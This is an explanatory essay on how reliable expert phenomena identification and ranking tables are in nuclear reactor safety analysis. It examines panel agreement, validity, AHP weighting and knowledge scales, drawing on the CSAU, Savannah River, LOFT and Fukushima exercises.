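# How reliable are phenomena identification and ranking tables as expert judgement?

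## What a phenomena ranking table is and what would make one reliable

A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) is a list, drawn up by a panel of experts, of the physical processes that could matter in a given accident. The panel rates how important each process is and, usually, how well it is understood. Nuclear engineers and regulators use the ratings to decide which processes their computer models must get right and which experiments to pay for. The method dates from the late 1980s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has sponsored three such exercises since 2019 on new or more heavily used reactor fuels, according to its web page *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*. The April 2019 panel dealt with chromium-coated cladding (the metal tube around the fuel), and its report helped the NRC write interim guidance for its staff.

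The panels can be small. In *A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) exercise for nuclear power plant*, Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues worked with seven fire scientists and a facilitator on fire modelling. Such a panel's rankings are opinions informed by data and calculations, so their value as a guide to research depends on how good those opinions are.

### Why engineers needed a ranking

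Since January 1974, US rules have required a reactor's owner to show by calculation that the emergency cooling system would cope with a broken coolant pipe. Among other limits, the cladding must stay below 2200 °F (1204 °C). The 1974 rules also prescribed pessimistic assumptions. For example, analysts had to assume 20 per cent more decay heat than the standard of the day gave. Decay heat is the heat that radioactive products in the fuel keep releasing after the chain reaction stops. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) cites an early study that removed five of these assumptions one after another, which lowered the calculated peak temperature late in the accident by about 700 °F (390 °C). Owners who could claim some of that margin might run their plants at higher power or refuel them less often.

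In August 1988 the NRC approved a revised rule that kept the temperature limit. Owners could still use the old method, but they could now use a realistic ("best-estimate") accident code instead, provided they quantified its uncertainty and included that uncertainty when comparing the result with the limit. To show that anyone could do this, the NRC and its contractors devised a fourteen-step procedure called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU).

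The number of processes made it hard to quantify them all. For the early part of the accident, the CSAU team varied seven parameters, and its fitted approximation to the code's output rested on 184 calculated temperatures, most of them from cases in which two or more parameters changed together. Seven parameters form 21 pairs, whereas the 67 entries in an OECD catalogue of phenomena, which Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh used as one of their starting points in *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis*, would form 2,211. Boyack and his co-authors concluded that quantifying every process would take too many resources, and that the effort would be misplaced because a plant's behaviour does not depend equally on all of them. Step 3 of CSAU, the PIRT, is therefore to list the processes, rank them, and carry only the significant ones forward. *The role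 of the PIRT process in experiments* (Wilson and Boyack, 1998) describes how the PIRT then became a general way to set out, in order of importance, what a safety code has to represent.

### The accident in most of the early tables

CSAU's test case, and the source of many later examples, was a large-break loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) in a pressurized water reactor. In this accident, a main coolant pipe breaks, and the hot, highly pressurized water flashes to steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still holds a great deal of heat, and decay heat adds more. This first phase, the blowdown, ends when tanks of pressurized water called accumulators begin to empty into the system. Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors put that at about 12 seconds for LOFT, a test reactor built at one-sixtieth scale. During the refill, which lasts about 20 seconds, emergency water fills the bottom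 of the vessel, though some of it flows around the core and out of the break (bypass). The reflood begins when water rises into the core and lasts until the water has cooled and covered all the fuel, which can take minutes. Steam from the boiling water pushes back against the incoming water (steam binding). Throughout the accident, the concern is how hot the cladding gets, because hot cladding reacts with steam and turns brittle.

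### From objective to documented table

A panel first decides what the table is for. A Japanese national project compiled *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident* after the 2011 meltdowns to find out which processes a code must include to estimate where the molten fuel had ended up, since radiation kept people from going to look. The panel then chooses the plant and the scenario. A process that dominates in one reactor may hardly occur in another, so the Japanese project used the course of events in Unit 3 as its base case and drew on Units 1 and 2 for particular events.

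The panel then needs a figure of merit, the quantity against which it judges importance. For the large-break LOCA this was the peak cladding temperature. The choice is not always so obvious. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, studied a pipe break in a production reactor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and weighed four candidates for the first two seconds. Keeping the core in a shape that water can cool was the least restrictive criterion, but they doubted that enough test data existed to evaluate it. They chose the onset of significant voids (large amounts of steam) because the data existed or soon would. Their ratings therefore reflect importance to steam formation, which comes before damage and is easier to study. A process that matters little for steam formation could in principle matter a good deal for melting.

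Dividing the accident into time phases and the plant into components makes the listing manageable. The Fukushima project used four phases and 16 subsystems. Within each, the panel lists every plausible phenomenon, which for that project meant anything that may influence the figure of merit. In practice, the word "phenomenon" is used broadly. Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors count component functions, conditions and plant status as well as processes, so the temperature of an accumulator and the initial power of the core both qualify. Coles, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise*, applied the method to plant operating states and types of outage, which are hardly phenomena.

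The panel then rates the importance of each phenomenon. On the common scale, "high" means a dominant effect on the figure of merit, "medium" a moderate one and "low" a small one. Some panels use numbers from 1 to 9, and some derive them from many pairwise comparisons by the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Rating knowledge is a separate step that seems to have been added later. Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors complain that traditional tables consider importance alone, and the steps they take from Wilson and Boyack include no knowledge rating. In the Fukushima table, each phenomenon is rated as known, partially known or unknown.

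A screening rule uses the ratings to select which phenomena get further work. Some panels carry forward only the phenomena they rated high, while others include those rated medium too. Hanson and colleagues kept phenomena ranked 5 to 9, about 27 per cent of the plausible ones. The last element is the record. CSAU calls for a justified and documented ranking, so that an outsider can see the reasons as well as the ratings.

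After the ranking and before the screening, analysts in Wilson and Boyack's version run sensitivity calculations to confirm the ranks. The Fukushima project adapted the same process, but its ten steps do not include these calculations.

### Three rows

The rows below come from the table that Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors made for a LOFT test. The numbers are AHP weights, which show how much each phenomenon matters relative to the others in the same component. The fuel rod weights add up to one in each phase, within rounding.

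| Component | Phenomenon | Blowdown | Refill | Reflood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel rod | Stored energy | 0.735 | 0.532 | 0.068 | Low |
| Fuel rod | Decay heat | 0.058 | 0.185 | 0.363 | Low |
| Core | Heat transfer after steam has blanketed the rods | 0.171 | 0.245 | 0.092 | High |

Stored energy, the heat already in the fuel when the pipe breaks, dominates at the start but hardly matters by the reflood. Decay heat becomes more important over time and ends as the most important item for the fuel rod. Because importance changes in this way, panels rate each phase separately. Decay heat is also well understood, with good correlations and low uncertainty. If the table rated only importance, researchers would be directed to study decay heat. With a second column for how well each phenomenon is understood, they can instead study heat transfer through a steam blanket, which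 is less important but poorly modelled. That item reached the final list for further uncertainty analysis, and decay heat did not. The table is described in its source as a demonstration that would need more expertise to confirm, so it is a better guide to the form of a PIRT than to the physics.

### What a rating claims

When a panel rates steam binding "high" in a PIRT, it means that steam binding would greatly change the peak temperature if this pipe broke in this plant. The rating doesn't correspond to a particular number of degrees. A PIRT also contains no probabilities, so estimating how often pipes break requires other methods.

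In CSAU, the probability is calculated ten steps after the ranking. The team ran the code over ranges of the parameters selected through the PIRT, fitted a surface to the results, drew 50,000 random samples from it and added allowances for effects that they had bounded separately. They could then state with 95 per cent probability that the peak temperature would not exceed 1572 °F (about 856 °C). If the panel had wrongly left out an important parameter, the final figure would have looked just as precise.

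Hanson and colleagues also saw their ranks as a first technical basis for choosing experiments. Here too, they claim only that the table indicates where effort should go first, so judging its reliability means asking whether those are the right places.

### Agreement and validity

"Reliable" can mean at least four things here, and good performance on one is weak evidence about the next.

1. Does an expert who rates the same phenomenon twice, some months apart and with no new evidence, give the same rating?
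2. Do the members of a panel agree with one another, above all before discussion has drawn them together?
3. Would a separate panel with the same plant, scenario and figure of merit produce the same table?
4. Do the ratings match what experiments or the real system later show?

The first three concern agreement. The fourth is validity.

An expert's comparisons can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Dimenna and Larson (1990), in *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems*, illustrate inconsistency with sports teams in which A beats B, B beats C, and yet C beats A. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) scores this kind of inconsistency, and a perfectly consistent set of comparisons scores zero. But an expert who got every comparison exactly backwards would also score zero. Dimenna and Larson write that the judgements rest on engineering experience and that none of the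 techniques is "a magic formula or crystal ball".

Panels can agree and still be wrong. In a hypothetical example, two panels rate five phenomena in the same accident, and tests follow some years later.

| Phenomenon | Panel A | Panel B | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through the break | High | High | High |
| Decay heat | High | High | High |
| Steam binding | High | High | High |
| Gas dissolved in the cooling water | Low | Low | High |
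| Heat lost through pipe walls | Low | Low | Low |

The panels agree on all five and are right on four. Their one mistake is on a phenomenon that both would have screened out. Comparing A with B could not have exposed it, because both panels had studied runs of the same code, which had no model of dissolved gas. The code in the CSAU demonstration lacked the same model, though the team there knew it and estimated the effect separately, at only 18 °F (10 °C). A code's faults can also affect ratings in practice. One of the panels that Hanson and colleagues convened withdrew a rating after concluding that code problems had unduly influenced it.

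Nuclear fuel provides a real example of the same problem, although no PIRT was involved at the time. Boyack, Motta and colleagues (2001), in *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, recall that in the 1970s the data reached a burnup (the energy extracted per tonne of fuel) of about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne. The prevailing belief was that the data could be extrapolated somewhat further, and regulators permitted burnup up to 62. By the mid-1980s, measurements at higher burnup showed changes in the structure of the fuel pellets and faster corrosion of the cladding. Other phenomena were at work, and the extrapolation no longer held. The NRC later commissioned a PIRT panel to help determine which of these phenomena mattered.

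The level of agreement between two panels limits how accurate they can be on average, but does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. If they rate the same phenomenon differently against the same figure of merit, at most one of them is right. So if they differ on 40 per cent of the list, their average accuracy cannot be above 80 per cent. If they agree on everything, their accuracy could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

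Measuring validity directly is hard because "later evidence" comes in several kinds. The easiest to get is a sensitivity calculation, but this tests a rating against a code. *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis* (Yurko and Buongiorno, 2011) treats ranking processes by their importance in the code as a separate task from the traditional ranking by expert opinion. Experiments are better evidence, but nobody tests a main pipe break on a working power station, and most test rigs are much smaller than the plant. When the CSAU team's colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared the code with tests of emergency water flowing down into the vessel, the code predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel in the small rigs and too little in a full-scale one. A panel that had checked its view of bypass against real data from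 the small rigs alone would still have misjudged how the code errs for the plant.

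## How far separate panels agree about the same accident

Published tables often list different phenomena, and two panels' ratings can be compared only for phenomena that both listed. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues compared three tables, all for a large-break LOCA in similar pressurized water reactors with four coolant loops. One came from the original CSAU demonstration, one from the French reactor builder AREVA, and one from the US builder Westinghouse with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that US utilities fund. The entries differ so much that they call it "a serious issue" for the method.

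### Three lists for one kind of accident

AREVA's list has 24 entries, CSAU's has 18, and the Westinghouse/EPRI list has 30. Gol-Mohamad returned to the comparison in his doctoral dissertation, *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Uncertainty Analysis (IMTHUA)* (Pourgol-Mohammad, 2007), where he counted 17 phenomena for CSAU and 30 for Westinghouse/EPRI. He gave the gap as an example of how a method that starts from a panel's list can miss phenomena.

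Much of the gap comes from entries that describe the state of the plant rather than physical phenomena. Eleven of AREVA's entries are plant parameters, such as the water level in the pressurizer and whether grid power is available. Twelve of the Westinghouse/EPRI entries are starting conditions or describe how power is spread across the core. CSAU's column has only one such entry, the core power. Without these entries, the lists have 13, 17 and 18 items. CSAU still accounts for the state of the plant, but does so in step 11, eight steps after the ranking (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988, *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*).

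Counts also depend on how finely a panel divides the physics. CSAU's 18 entries are subdivisions of six phenomena, and one of these, stored energy and fuel response, accounts for about half of the entries. The overview by Boyack and colleagues also gives 18 parameters, but its list is slightly different. It separates the heat capacity of the fuel from that of the cladding and has a single entry for gas. The later comparison merges the two heat capacities and splits the gas into two entries, although nobody's view of the accident had changed.

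A fairer comparison matches entries by meaning. The table below does this for CSAU's six phenomena.

| CSAU phenomenon | AREVA | Westinghouse/EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through the break | Break flow | Critical flow, break type |
| Emergency water bypassing the core | Bypass | Bypass |
| Steam binding | Steam binding, with entrainment (droplets carried by steam) as a separate entry | Entrainment and steam binding as one entry |
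| Non-condensable gas | Nitrogen discharged from the accumulators | Effect of nitrogen injection |
| Stored energy and fuel response | Core power and its axial distribution | Fuel conductivity, heat transfer across the gap inside the rod, local peaking |
| Flow of water and steam through the pumps | No entry | No entry |

Four of the six appear on every list. The fuel entries overlap only in part, since AREVA's column lacks fuel conductivity and the gap between pellet and cladding. The pumps appear only in CSAU's column, although the Westinghouse/EPRI entry for resistance in the broken loop may partly overlap with that entry.

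CSAU lacks some entries that other tables include. Westinghouse and EPRI have several about cladding that swells and bursts, and one about how fast the cladding reacts chemically. Part of the reason CSAU omits these, according to Boyack and colleagues, is that their calculated temperatures stayed below the point where the cladding begins to oxidize. Only AREVA lists the spacers that hold the fuel rods apart, and the tendency of rising steam to hold back water at the plate above the core.

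These could be real disagreements about importance, but the comparison contains no ratings, so the blanks are ambiguous. For example, CSAU's experts may have rated the spacers low, counted them as part of something else, or never considered them. They disagreed with AREVA's panel only if they rated the spacers low.

Differences among the minor entries may still matter. Pourgol-Mohammad points out that CSAU and similar methods cut a list of around 50 phenomena to five or six. He argues that if each discarded phenomenon contributed 2 to 5 per cent of the total uncertainty, their combined effect would almost equal that of the important ones. His percentages are too high, because 44 phenomena at 2 per cent each would make up 88 per cent of the total, but at just over 1 per cent each they would still make up half. Two panels could therefore agree completely on the top six and both leave out a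 large part of the uncertainty.

Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors want a handbook that lists every phenomenon, condition and component state, as a common starting point for panels. The OECD catalogue is a beginning, but it covers only physical phenomena. A handbook would settle which phenomena to split and which to lump together, which would make the remaining disagreements easier to interpret. But panels would also agree more often just because they had the same list, and a phenomenon missing from the handbook could be missing from every table.

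### Three panels rank the same reactor

The closest thing to a replication is the Savannah River study by Hanson and colleagues, in which three panels ranked phenomena for the same plant, accident and figures of merit. The plant was the L-Reactor, where six loops carried coolant to a shallow tank, the water plenum, from which it flowed down through the fuel. In the assumed accident, a pipe in one loop breaks clean through and one of the remaining emergency injection points also fails.

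The panels ranked two phases of the accident separately. In the first two seconds, the flow to some of the fuel probably falls before the reactor has shut down. Steam may then form and reduce the flow further, until the fuel overheats and melts locally. In the later phase, emergency water enters the loops until it balances the water leaving through the break.

One panel was a technical advisory group from universities, industry and national laboratories other than Savannah River. Another consisted of senior analysts at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, and the third of Savannah River Laboratory staff from experiments, analysis and operations. The panels shared only plant data, results from simulations and experiments, and the general aims and format of the tables. Each panel ranked phenomena from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant low importance, 4 to 6 medium and 7 to 9 high. Hanson and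 colleagues called a phenomenon "dominant" if its final rank was 5 or more.

They printed part of the comparison for the first phase to show how they had resolved differences. It has 28 rows with ranks for four components, plus a note on a fifth component that they deleted. Only three of the 28 phenomena have ranks from all three panels, and 20 have a rank from just one. A blank meant that the panel had not considered the phenomenon or had included it under another heading, so here too the panels' lists of phenomena differed more visibly than their ratings.

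The table below lists the eight phenomena that at least two panels ranked. Where a phenomenon has three ranks, they come from the advisory group, Idaho and Savannah River, in that order.

| Phenomenon | Original ranks | Range | Do the ranks fall on both sides of the cut-off at 5? | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing in the fuel assembly | 8, 9, 3 | 6 | Yes | 9 |
| Pressure distribution in the water plenum | 5, 9, 6 | 4 | No | 6 |
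| Dissolved gas in the fuel assembly | 2, 2, 4 | 2 | No | 3 |
| Flow in the septifoil (a control-rod housing) | 2, 9 | 7 | Yes | 2 |
| Distribution of flow among channels in the fuel assembly | 5, 3 | 2 | Yes | 7 |
| Heat transfer to liquid water | 6, 5 | 1 | No | 6 |
| Boiling at the fuel surface while the bulk water is still below boiling point | 9, 8 | 1 | No | 9 |
| Nozzle stall in the water plenum | 2, 2 | 0 | No | 2 |

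Flashing is the sudden boiling of water when its pressure drops. The Savannah River panel ranked it 3 because its members thought it unlikely during the first two seconds. They later accepted a high rank pending confirmation, and flashing finished as one of the two highest-ranked phenomena for that phase. The choice of panel could decide whether flashing got any further study, because a cut-off at 5 would have removed it if the laboratory had relied on its own panel alone. The high rank still awaited confirmation, so the difference does not show that the Savannah River panel was wrong.

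The dispute over pressure in the water plenum had a different cause. The Idaho analysts later withdrew their rating of 9 because of code problems, and then agreed with the other panels. All three original ranks were 5 or higher, so this mistake would not have changed which phenomena went forward. Still, it shows how hard it is to follow Hanson and colleagues' instruction to consciously reject a code's influence. Panels also learn about an accident from code simulations, and in the published account, the Idaho analysts reconsidered only after the comparison had exposed the difference.

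The widest gap, between ranks of 2 and 9 for flow in the septifoil, came from a misunderstanding about the scale, not a disagreement about the reactor's physics. The panels were supposed to rank each phenomenon within its own component. The Savannah River panel had instead given each phenomenon that occurs in many components one rank for the whole system and used it in every component. It lowered its 9 once this became clear. Better instructions could probably have prevented the misunderstanding.

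Merging phenomena also changed their ranks. Two panels had ranked the distribution of flow among channels at 5 and 3, and one had given a 6 to a closely related entry, "subaxial flow". The advisory group combined the two entries and ranked the result 7, higher than any panel had ranked either part. The higher rank is reasonable because a broader phenomenon can have a larger effect than its parts, but it means that a rank depends partly on how finely a panel divides its list. A panel that splits a process into four may rank every piece below the cut-off, while another treats the process as one phenomenon and keeps it.

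So, of the three widest gaps, only the one over flashing came from different beliefs about what would happen in the reactor.

The word "importance" may also cause confusion. The abstract of the full report on this work, *Development of a phenomena identification and ranking table for thermal-hydraulic phenomena*, first describes the ranks as importance to the safety criteria, and then as importance to the uncertainty in simulations of the reactor. The two can differ a great deal, as they do for decay heat. Two experts who agree on all the physics could still rank it differently, one high and the other low, if they understood the question differently.

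### How the rules handled disagreement

Hanson and colleagues did not discuss differences where all the ranks fell within the same band, or within one point of each other across two bands. This saved time, but the rule did not match their cut-off for dominant phenomena. It treats ranks of 4 and 6 as equivalent because both are "medium", even though 4 falls below the cut-off and 6 above it.

The advisory group settled larger differences mainly by technical argument and by checking whether the panels had used the same criteria. In the few cases where this failed, it kept the disputed phenomenon and gave it the highest rank proposed. It did not have to apply that rule to any of the printed disputes, because the panels involved accepted the changes.

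Taking the highest rank given by any panel makes it less likely that an important phenomenon is missed, but more likely that a trivial one is ranked too high. Suppose each of three panels independently has a 10 per cent chance of ranking a truly important phenomenon too low. The combined rank is too low only if all three make this mistake, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Suppose each panel also independently has a 10 per cent chance of ranking a trivial phenomenon too high. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 per cent. This may be acceptable for reactor safety, because an unnecessary calculation does less harm than an overlooked hazard. But it makes the list of important phenomena longer, and the benefit depends on the panels' mistakes being independent.

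Hanson and colleagues argue that the differences between the original tables prove the panels were independent. The differences do show that nobody simply copied, but the panels had exchanged simulation results and test data, so they could still share errors. The advisory group was also not fully separate, since three of its seven named members worked at the Idaho laboratory, which supplied another of the panels. The group both ranked the phenomena and resolved the disputes, and an outside referee would have made the final table stronger evidence.

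### Measuring agreement

The simplest single measure of the panels' agreement would be the percentage of phenomena they rate the same, but this can be high just because most phenomena are unimportant. If two panels each rate 90 per cent of a list "low", they will agree on at least 80 per cent of it, even if they rate entirely different phenomena above "low".

Weighted kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is calculated as

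κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

With linear weights, each pair of ratings gets a penalty of 0 if they match, 1 if they are one step apart (low and medium) and 2 if they are two steps apart (low and high). The observed disagreement is the average penalty. The expected disagreement is what the average penalty would be if each panel had given the same number of low, medium and high ratings but assigned them to the phenomena at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

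In this hypothetical example, two panels rate 20 phenomena.

| | Panel B: low | Panel B: medium | Panel B: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: low | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Panel A: medium | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel A: high | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two panels give the same rating to 14 of the 20 phenomena, or 70 per cent. The other six ratings are one step apart, so the average penalty is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. Each panel rates 70 per cent of the list low, 20 per cent medium and 10 per cent high. If these ratings were paired at random, 28 per cent of the pairs would be low and medium, 4 per cent medium and high, and 14 per cent low and high. Low and high are two steps apart, so those pairs count double and the expected penalty is 0.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which is much less impressive than 70 per cent agreement. The result is worse still for someone choosing experiments, because the panels agree on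 only one of the three phenomena that either of them rates high.

The calculation needs two complete sets of ratings for the same list on the same scale. The Savannah River comparison doesn't provide this, because only three of the printed phenomena have a rank from every panel. Counting the blanks as "low" would invent ratings, and leaving out the rows with blanks would discard most of the table. Hanson and colleagues also chose the printed rows to show how they resolved disputes, so these may contain more disagreement than the rest. The comparison of the three LOCA tables has no ratings. Neither study therefore supports an overall figure for agreement between panels. The Savannah River ranks do show that qualified panels with the same data can differ by six or seven points on a nine-point scale.

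### Consistency within a panel

Some panels use AHP to make their rankings more systematic. Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors justify it by saying that people are good at judging the relative importance of up to four or five items, but get worse as the number grows. AHP therefore breaks a long list into small groups before the pairwise comparisons begin. They found it especially useful because they had few experts.

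They give an example for the upper plenum, the space above the core. Each number below is how many times more important the analyst judged the row's phenomenon to be than the column's.

| | Phase separation | Entrainment | Two-phase convection | Countercurrent flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase separation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Entrainment | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two-phase convection | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
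| Countercurrent flow | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 | 1 |

The analyst makes only the six judgements above the diagonal, and the entries below it are their reciprocals. AHP then calculates four weights that fit the comparisons as a whole. If A is the table of numbers and w the list of weights, the weights must satisfy Aw = λw, where λ is the largest number for which this works (the principal eigenvalue). Scaled to add up to one, the weights are about 0.41 for phase separation, 0.11 for entrainment, 0.41 for two-phase convection and 0.06 for countercurrent flow.

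The same calculation measures how consistent the judgements are. If they were perfectly consistent, λ would equal 4, the number of phenomena. Here it is about 4.15. Dividing the excess by 3 (one less than the number of phenomena) gives 0.05, and dividing that by 0.90, the typical value for random comparisons of four items, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.06. Analysts usually accept ratios below 0.10. The small inconsistency arises because the analyst judged phase separation to be three times as important as entrainment and nine times as important as countercurrent flow. This implies that entrainment is three times as important as countercurrent flow, but the analyst rated them equal.

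If the analyst had got every comparison backwards, the consistency ratio would be the same, but countercurrent flow would be the most important phenomenon, with a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.06. In the Savannah River study, Hanson and colleagues ran AHP on each panel's ranking and dealt with the inconsistencies before the advisory group compared the tables, but the panels still disagreed about flashing.

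The choice of numbers also matters. Dimenna and Larson showed this with an imaginary choice between three cars, based on price, comfort and dealer service. They converted the same verbal judgements into numbers on two scales. On one scale "weak importance" counted as 3 and "absolute importance" as 9, and on the other they counted as 2 and 5.

| | Weight on the 1–9 scale | Weight on the 1–5 scale |
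|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Car B | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Car C | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The winning car's lead shrank, and the other two cars changed places. Dimenna and Larson did not expect such reversals to matter much in larger problems, and they advised against distinguishing between items with similar weights. That advice is hard to reconcile with a sharp cut-off, because phenomena just above and just below it have similar weights. They also found that the 1–9 scale tends to overwhelm phenomena of medium or low importance. Two panels with identical opinions could therefore keep different phenomena if their software used different scales.

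AHP leaves a record of every comparison, so a critic can find the judgement behind a surprising result and challenge it. Dimenna and Larson thought it could also make analysts consider interactions they might otherwise neglect. These advantages do not make up for having few experts, because the calculation turns one person's belief into a precise weight whether or not the belief is correct.

### Two groups, one final table

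An early project compared AHP with ordinary expert opinion. *Phenomena identification and ranking tables (PIRT) for LBLOCA*, a 1987 paper from the contractor that ran the Idaho laboratory, describes how two groups studied a large-break LOCA. A panel of experts identified the processes it considered most important for the peak cladding temperature. In parallel, a team of experienced analysts listed every plausible phenomenon, whether or not it seemed important, and compared each one with every other in the same component.

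This was a useful check on omissions, because the analysts did not limit themselves to the experts' selection. It is harder to interpret as a test of agreement, because the groups differed in both members and method, and either could explain a difference in the results. The experts also selected only the top of the list, so they gave no view on how the remaining phenomena compare with one another.

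Shaw, Larson and Dimenna documented the table more fully in a 1988 report for the NRC, NUREG/CR-5074. The CSAU team then summarized the expert and AHP rankings in a single PIRT. The overview by Boyack and colleagues lists the six resulting phenomena but not the two sets of ranks, so a reader cannot tell whether both groups had put all six at the top or had settled some of them by discussion. Dimenna and Larson likewise ranked phenomena by direct judgement and by AHP for an accident in which the steam generators lose their water supply, then combined the results into one list of five important items.

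*Identification and Ranking of Phenomena Leading to Peak Cladding Temperatures*, a study at Pennsylvania State University, deals with large pipe breaks in boiling water reactors, where the water boils inside the reactor vessel. Its two groups worked in sequence. A group of analysts drew up a table and compared it with existing tables and calculations for the same type of accident. A second panel then reviewed the ranks, looked for phenomena the analysts had missed, and examined the reasons for each rank. Finally, the two groups resolved their differences.

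Such a review can greatly improve a table, because a fresh reader may spot a missing phenomenon or a weak argument. The published tables also give a reason for every rank, so later readers can judge the arguments. But the review is not a replication, because the reviewers had seen the first group's answers. A reviewer who would have chosen "medium" independently may accept "high" when it comes with a plausible reason. To measure agreement, the second panel would have needed to make its own list and ratings before seeing the first group's, and the project would have needed to keep both versions. The Savannah River study did this, at least for the rows that it printed.

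### Tables that start from earlier tables

Most panels start from earlier tables. For their table of the LOFT test, Gol-Mohamad and his co-authors started from the 1988 table by Shaw, Larson and Dimenna, a later one for heavily used fuel, and the OECD catalogue. This was sensible, as it let them use work by many more experts than they could bring together themselves. But it also makes any similarity between their table and the older ones weak evidence that either is right.

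Of the three LOCA tables compared, only CSAU's listed flow through the pumps. It also appears on the final list for LOFT, along with break flow, steam binding and non-condensable gas, so four of CSAU's six phenomena have a clear counterpart there. The agreement about the pumps may not be independent, because the LOFT analysts started from the table drawn up for CSAU. They may also have had a good physical reason to keep pump flow on the list, since the operators in that test had disconnected the pumps from their flywheels, which normally keep them turning for a while after the power fails. The shared entry alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

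When a panel starts from an older table, the two tables can agree more often than independent ones would and also be more likely to omit the same phenomenon. Suppose a panel has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking an important phenomenon. If a second, equally good panel works independently, the chance that both overlook it is 1 per cent. If the second panel instead starts from the first one's list and notices the omission only half the time, the chance that both tables lack the phenomenon rises to 5 per cent.

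If the ratings of m panels have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two panels' errors is r, the average rating is only as accurate as the average from m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent panels. Three panels with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore as accurate as 1.5 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8, as about 1.15. Nobody has measured the correlation for these tables, but it is unlikely to be zero.

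Agreement between panels is weaker evidence when they share members. Griffith, Lellouche and Wilson belonged to both the team that wrote the CSAU overview and the advisory group for Savannah River. Dimenna, another member of the advisory group, had helped to write the 1988 table. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a subject as specialized as large-break accidents, and people who have done the exercise before probably do it better. But they also bring the same training, favourite experiments and blind spots to each panel. AREVA's and Westinghouse's tables came later than CSAU's and served the same US rule, so the four phenomena the three tables share are weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had worked independently.

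Later tables are more informative where they differ from earlier ones, especially if new evidence caused the change. *Phenomena identification and ranking tables for Westinghouse AP600 small break loss-of-coolant accident* covers a reactor designed to cool itself largely by gravity and natural circulation. A revision of that report added new experimental evidence about how the reactor behaves when a small pipe breaks. A rank that the panel changed after seeing the tests is easier to interpret than an unchanged one, which could reflect either the evidence or deference to the earlier panel.

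## How panels rate knowledge and turn votes into research priorities

A knowledge rating helps a panel avoid recommending research on what researchers already understand, but the NRC's panel on high-burnup fuel still regarded it as a new step in 2001. According to the panel's report, by Boyack and colleagues, members of earlier panels had tended to rate a phenomenon as highly important when they knew little about it. A second column let members record their lack of knowledge separately from the phenomenon's importance.

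This works only if everyone means the same thing by "knowledge". One engineer may be thinking of how well scientists understand the physics, another of how many good measurements exist, and a third of how well a code reproduces the process. Their answers can differ because programmers can tune a code to match the available tests without understanding why it matches, and a process that is simple in principle may be hard to calculate in the shape of a real reactor.

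### What the knowledge scales measure

In 2007, five panels rated phenomena for a proposed helium-cooled reactor with a graphite core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* contains their tables. The panel on accidents and heat flow and the Japanese project on Fukushima both used scales that look much like the one from 2001.

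| Panel | Levels | What the levels describe |
|---|---|---|
| High-burnup fuel (2001) | Known (75–100%), partially known (25–75%), unknown (0–25%) | Share of full knowledge and understanding of the phenomenon |
| Gas-cooled reactor (2007) | High (70–100%), medium (30–70%), low (0–30%) | Share of complete knowledge and understanding, and the adequacy of data and analytical tools |
| Fukushima | Known, partially known, unknown | State of knowledge about phenomena that affect the figure of merit |

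The 2001 and 2007 panels used different percentage ranges to define their knowledge ratings. If experts knew 72 per cent of what there is to know about a phenomenon, the 2001 panel would have rated it "partially known" and the 2007 panel would have rated it "high". The footnotes to the 2001 tables also end "partially known" at 70 per cent instead of 75, which leaves the range between those figures without a label. Nobody can say what 100 per cent of the knowledge about boiling would be, so panel members did not measure these percentages and instead each picked one of three words.

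The 2001 scale is worded only in terms of knowledge and understanding. Boyack and colleagues admit, however, that the panel sometimes rated how well its members knew a parameter and at other times how well they knew the parameter's effect on the accident.

This may explain some odd results. One working group rated the free volume of a fuel rod (the space inside it that gas can fill) for two of the panel's four tables. All seven voters called it partially known in the table on analysing the whole plant, while all five voters called it known in the table on analysing a single rod. Everyone rated it highly important both times, so the panel marked it for further attention in one table but not the other. Both answers could be right, because a manufacturer can know this volume well and still be unsure how it affects bursting. Boyack and colleagues recorded which question the panel was answering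 for each group of phenomena, but their formula for combining votes does not distinguish between the two questions.

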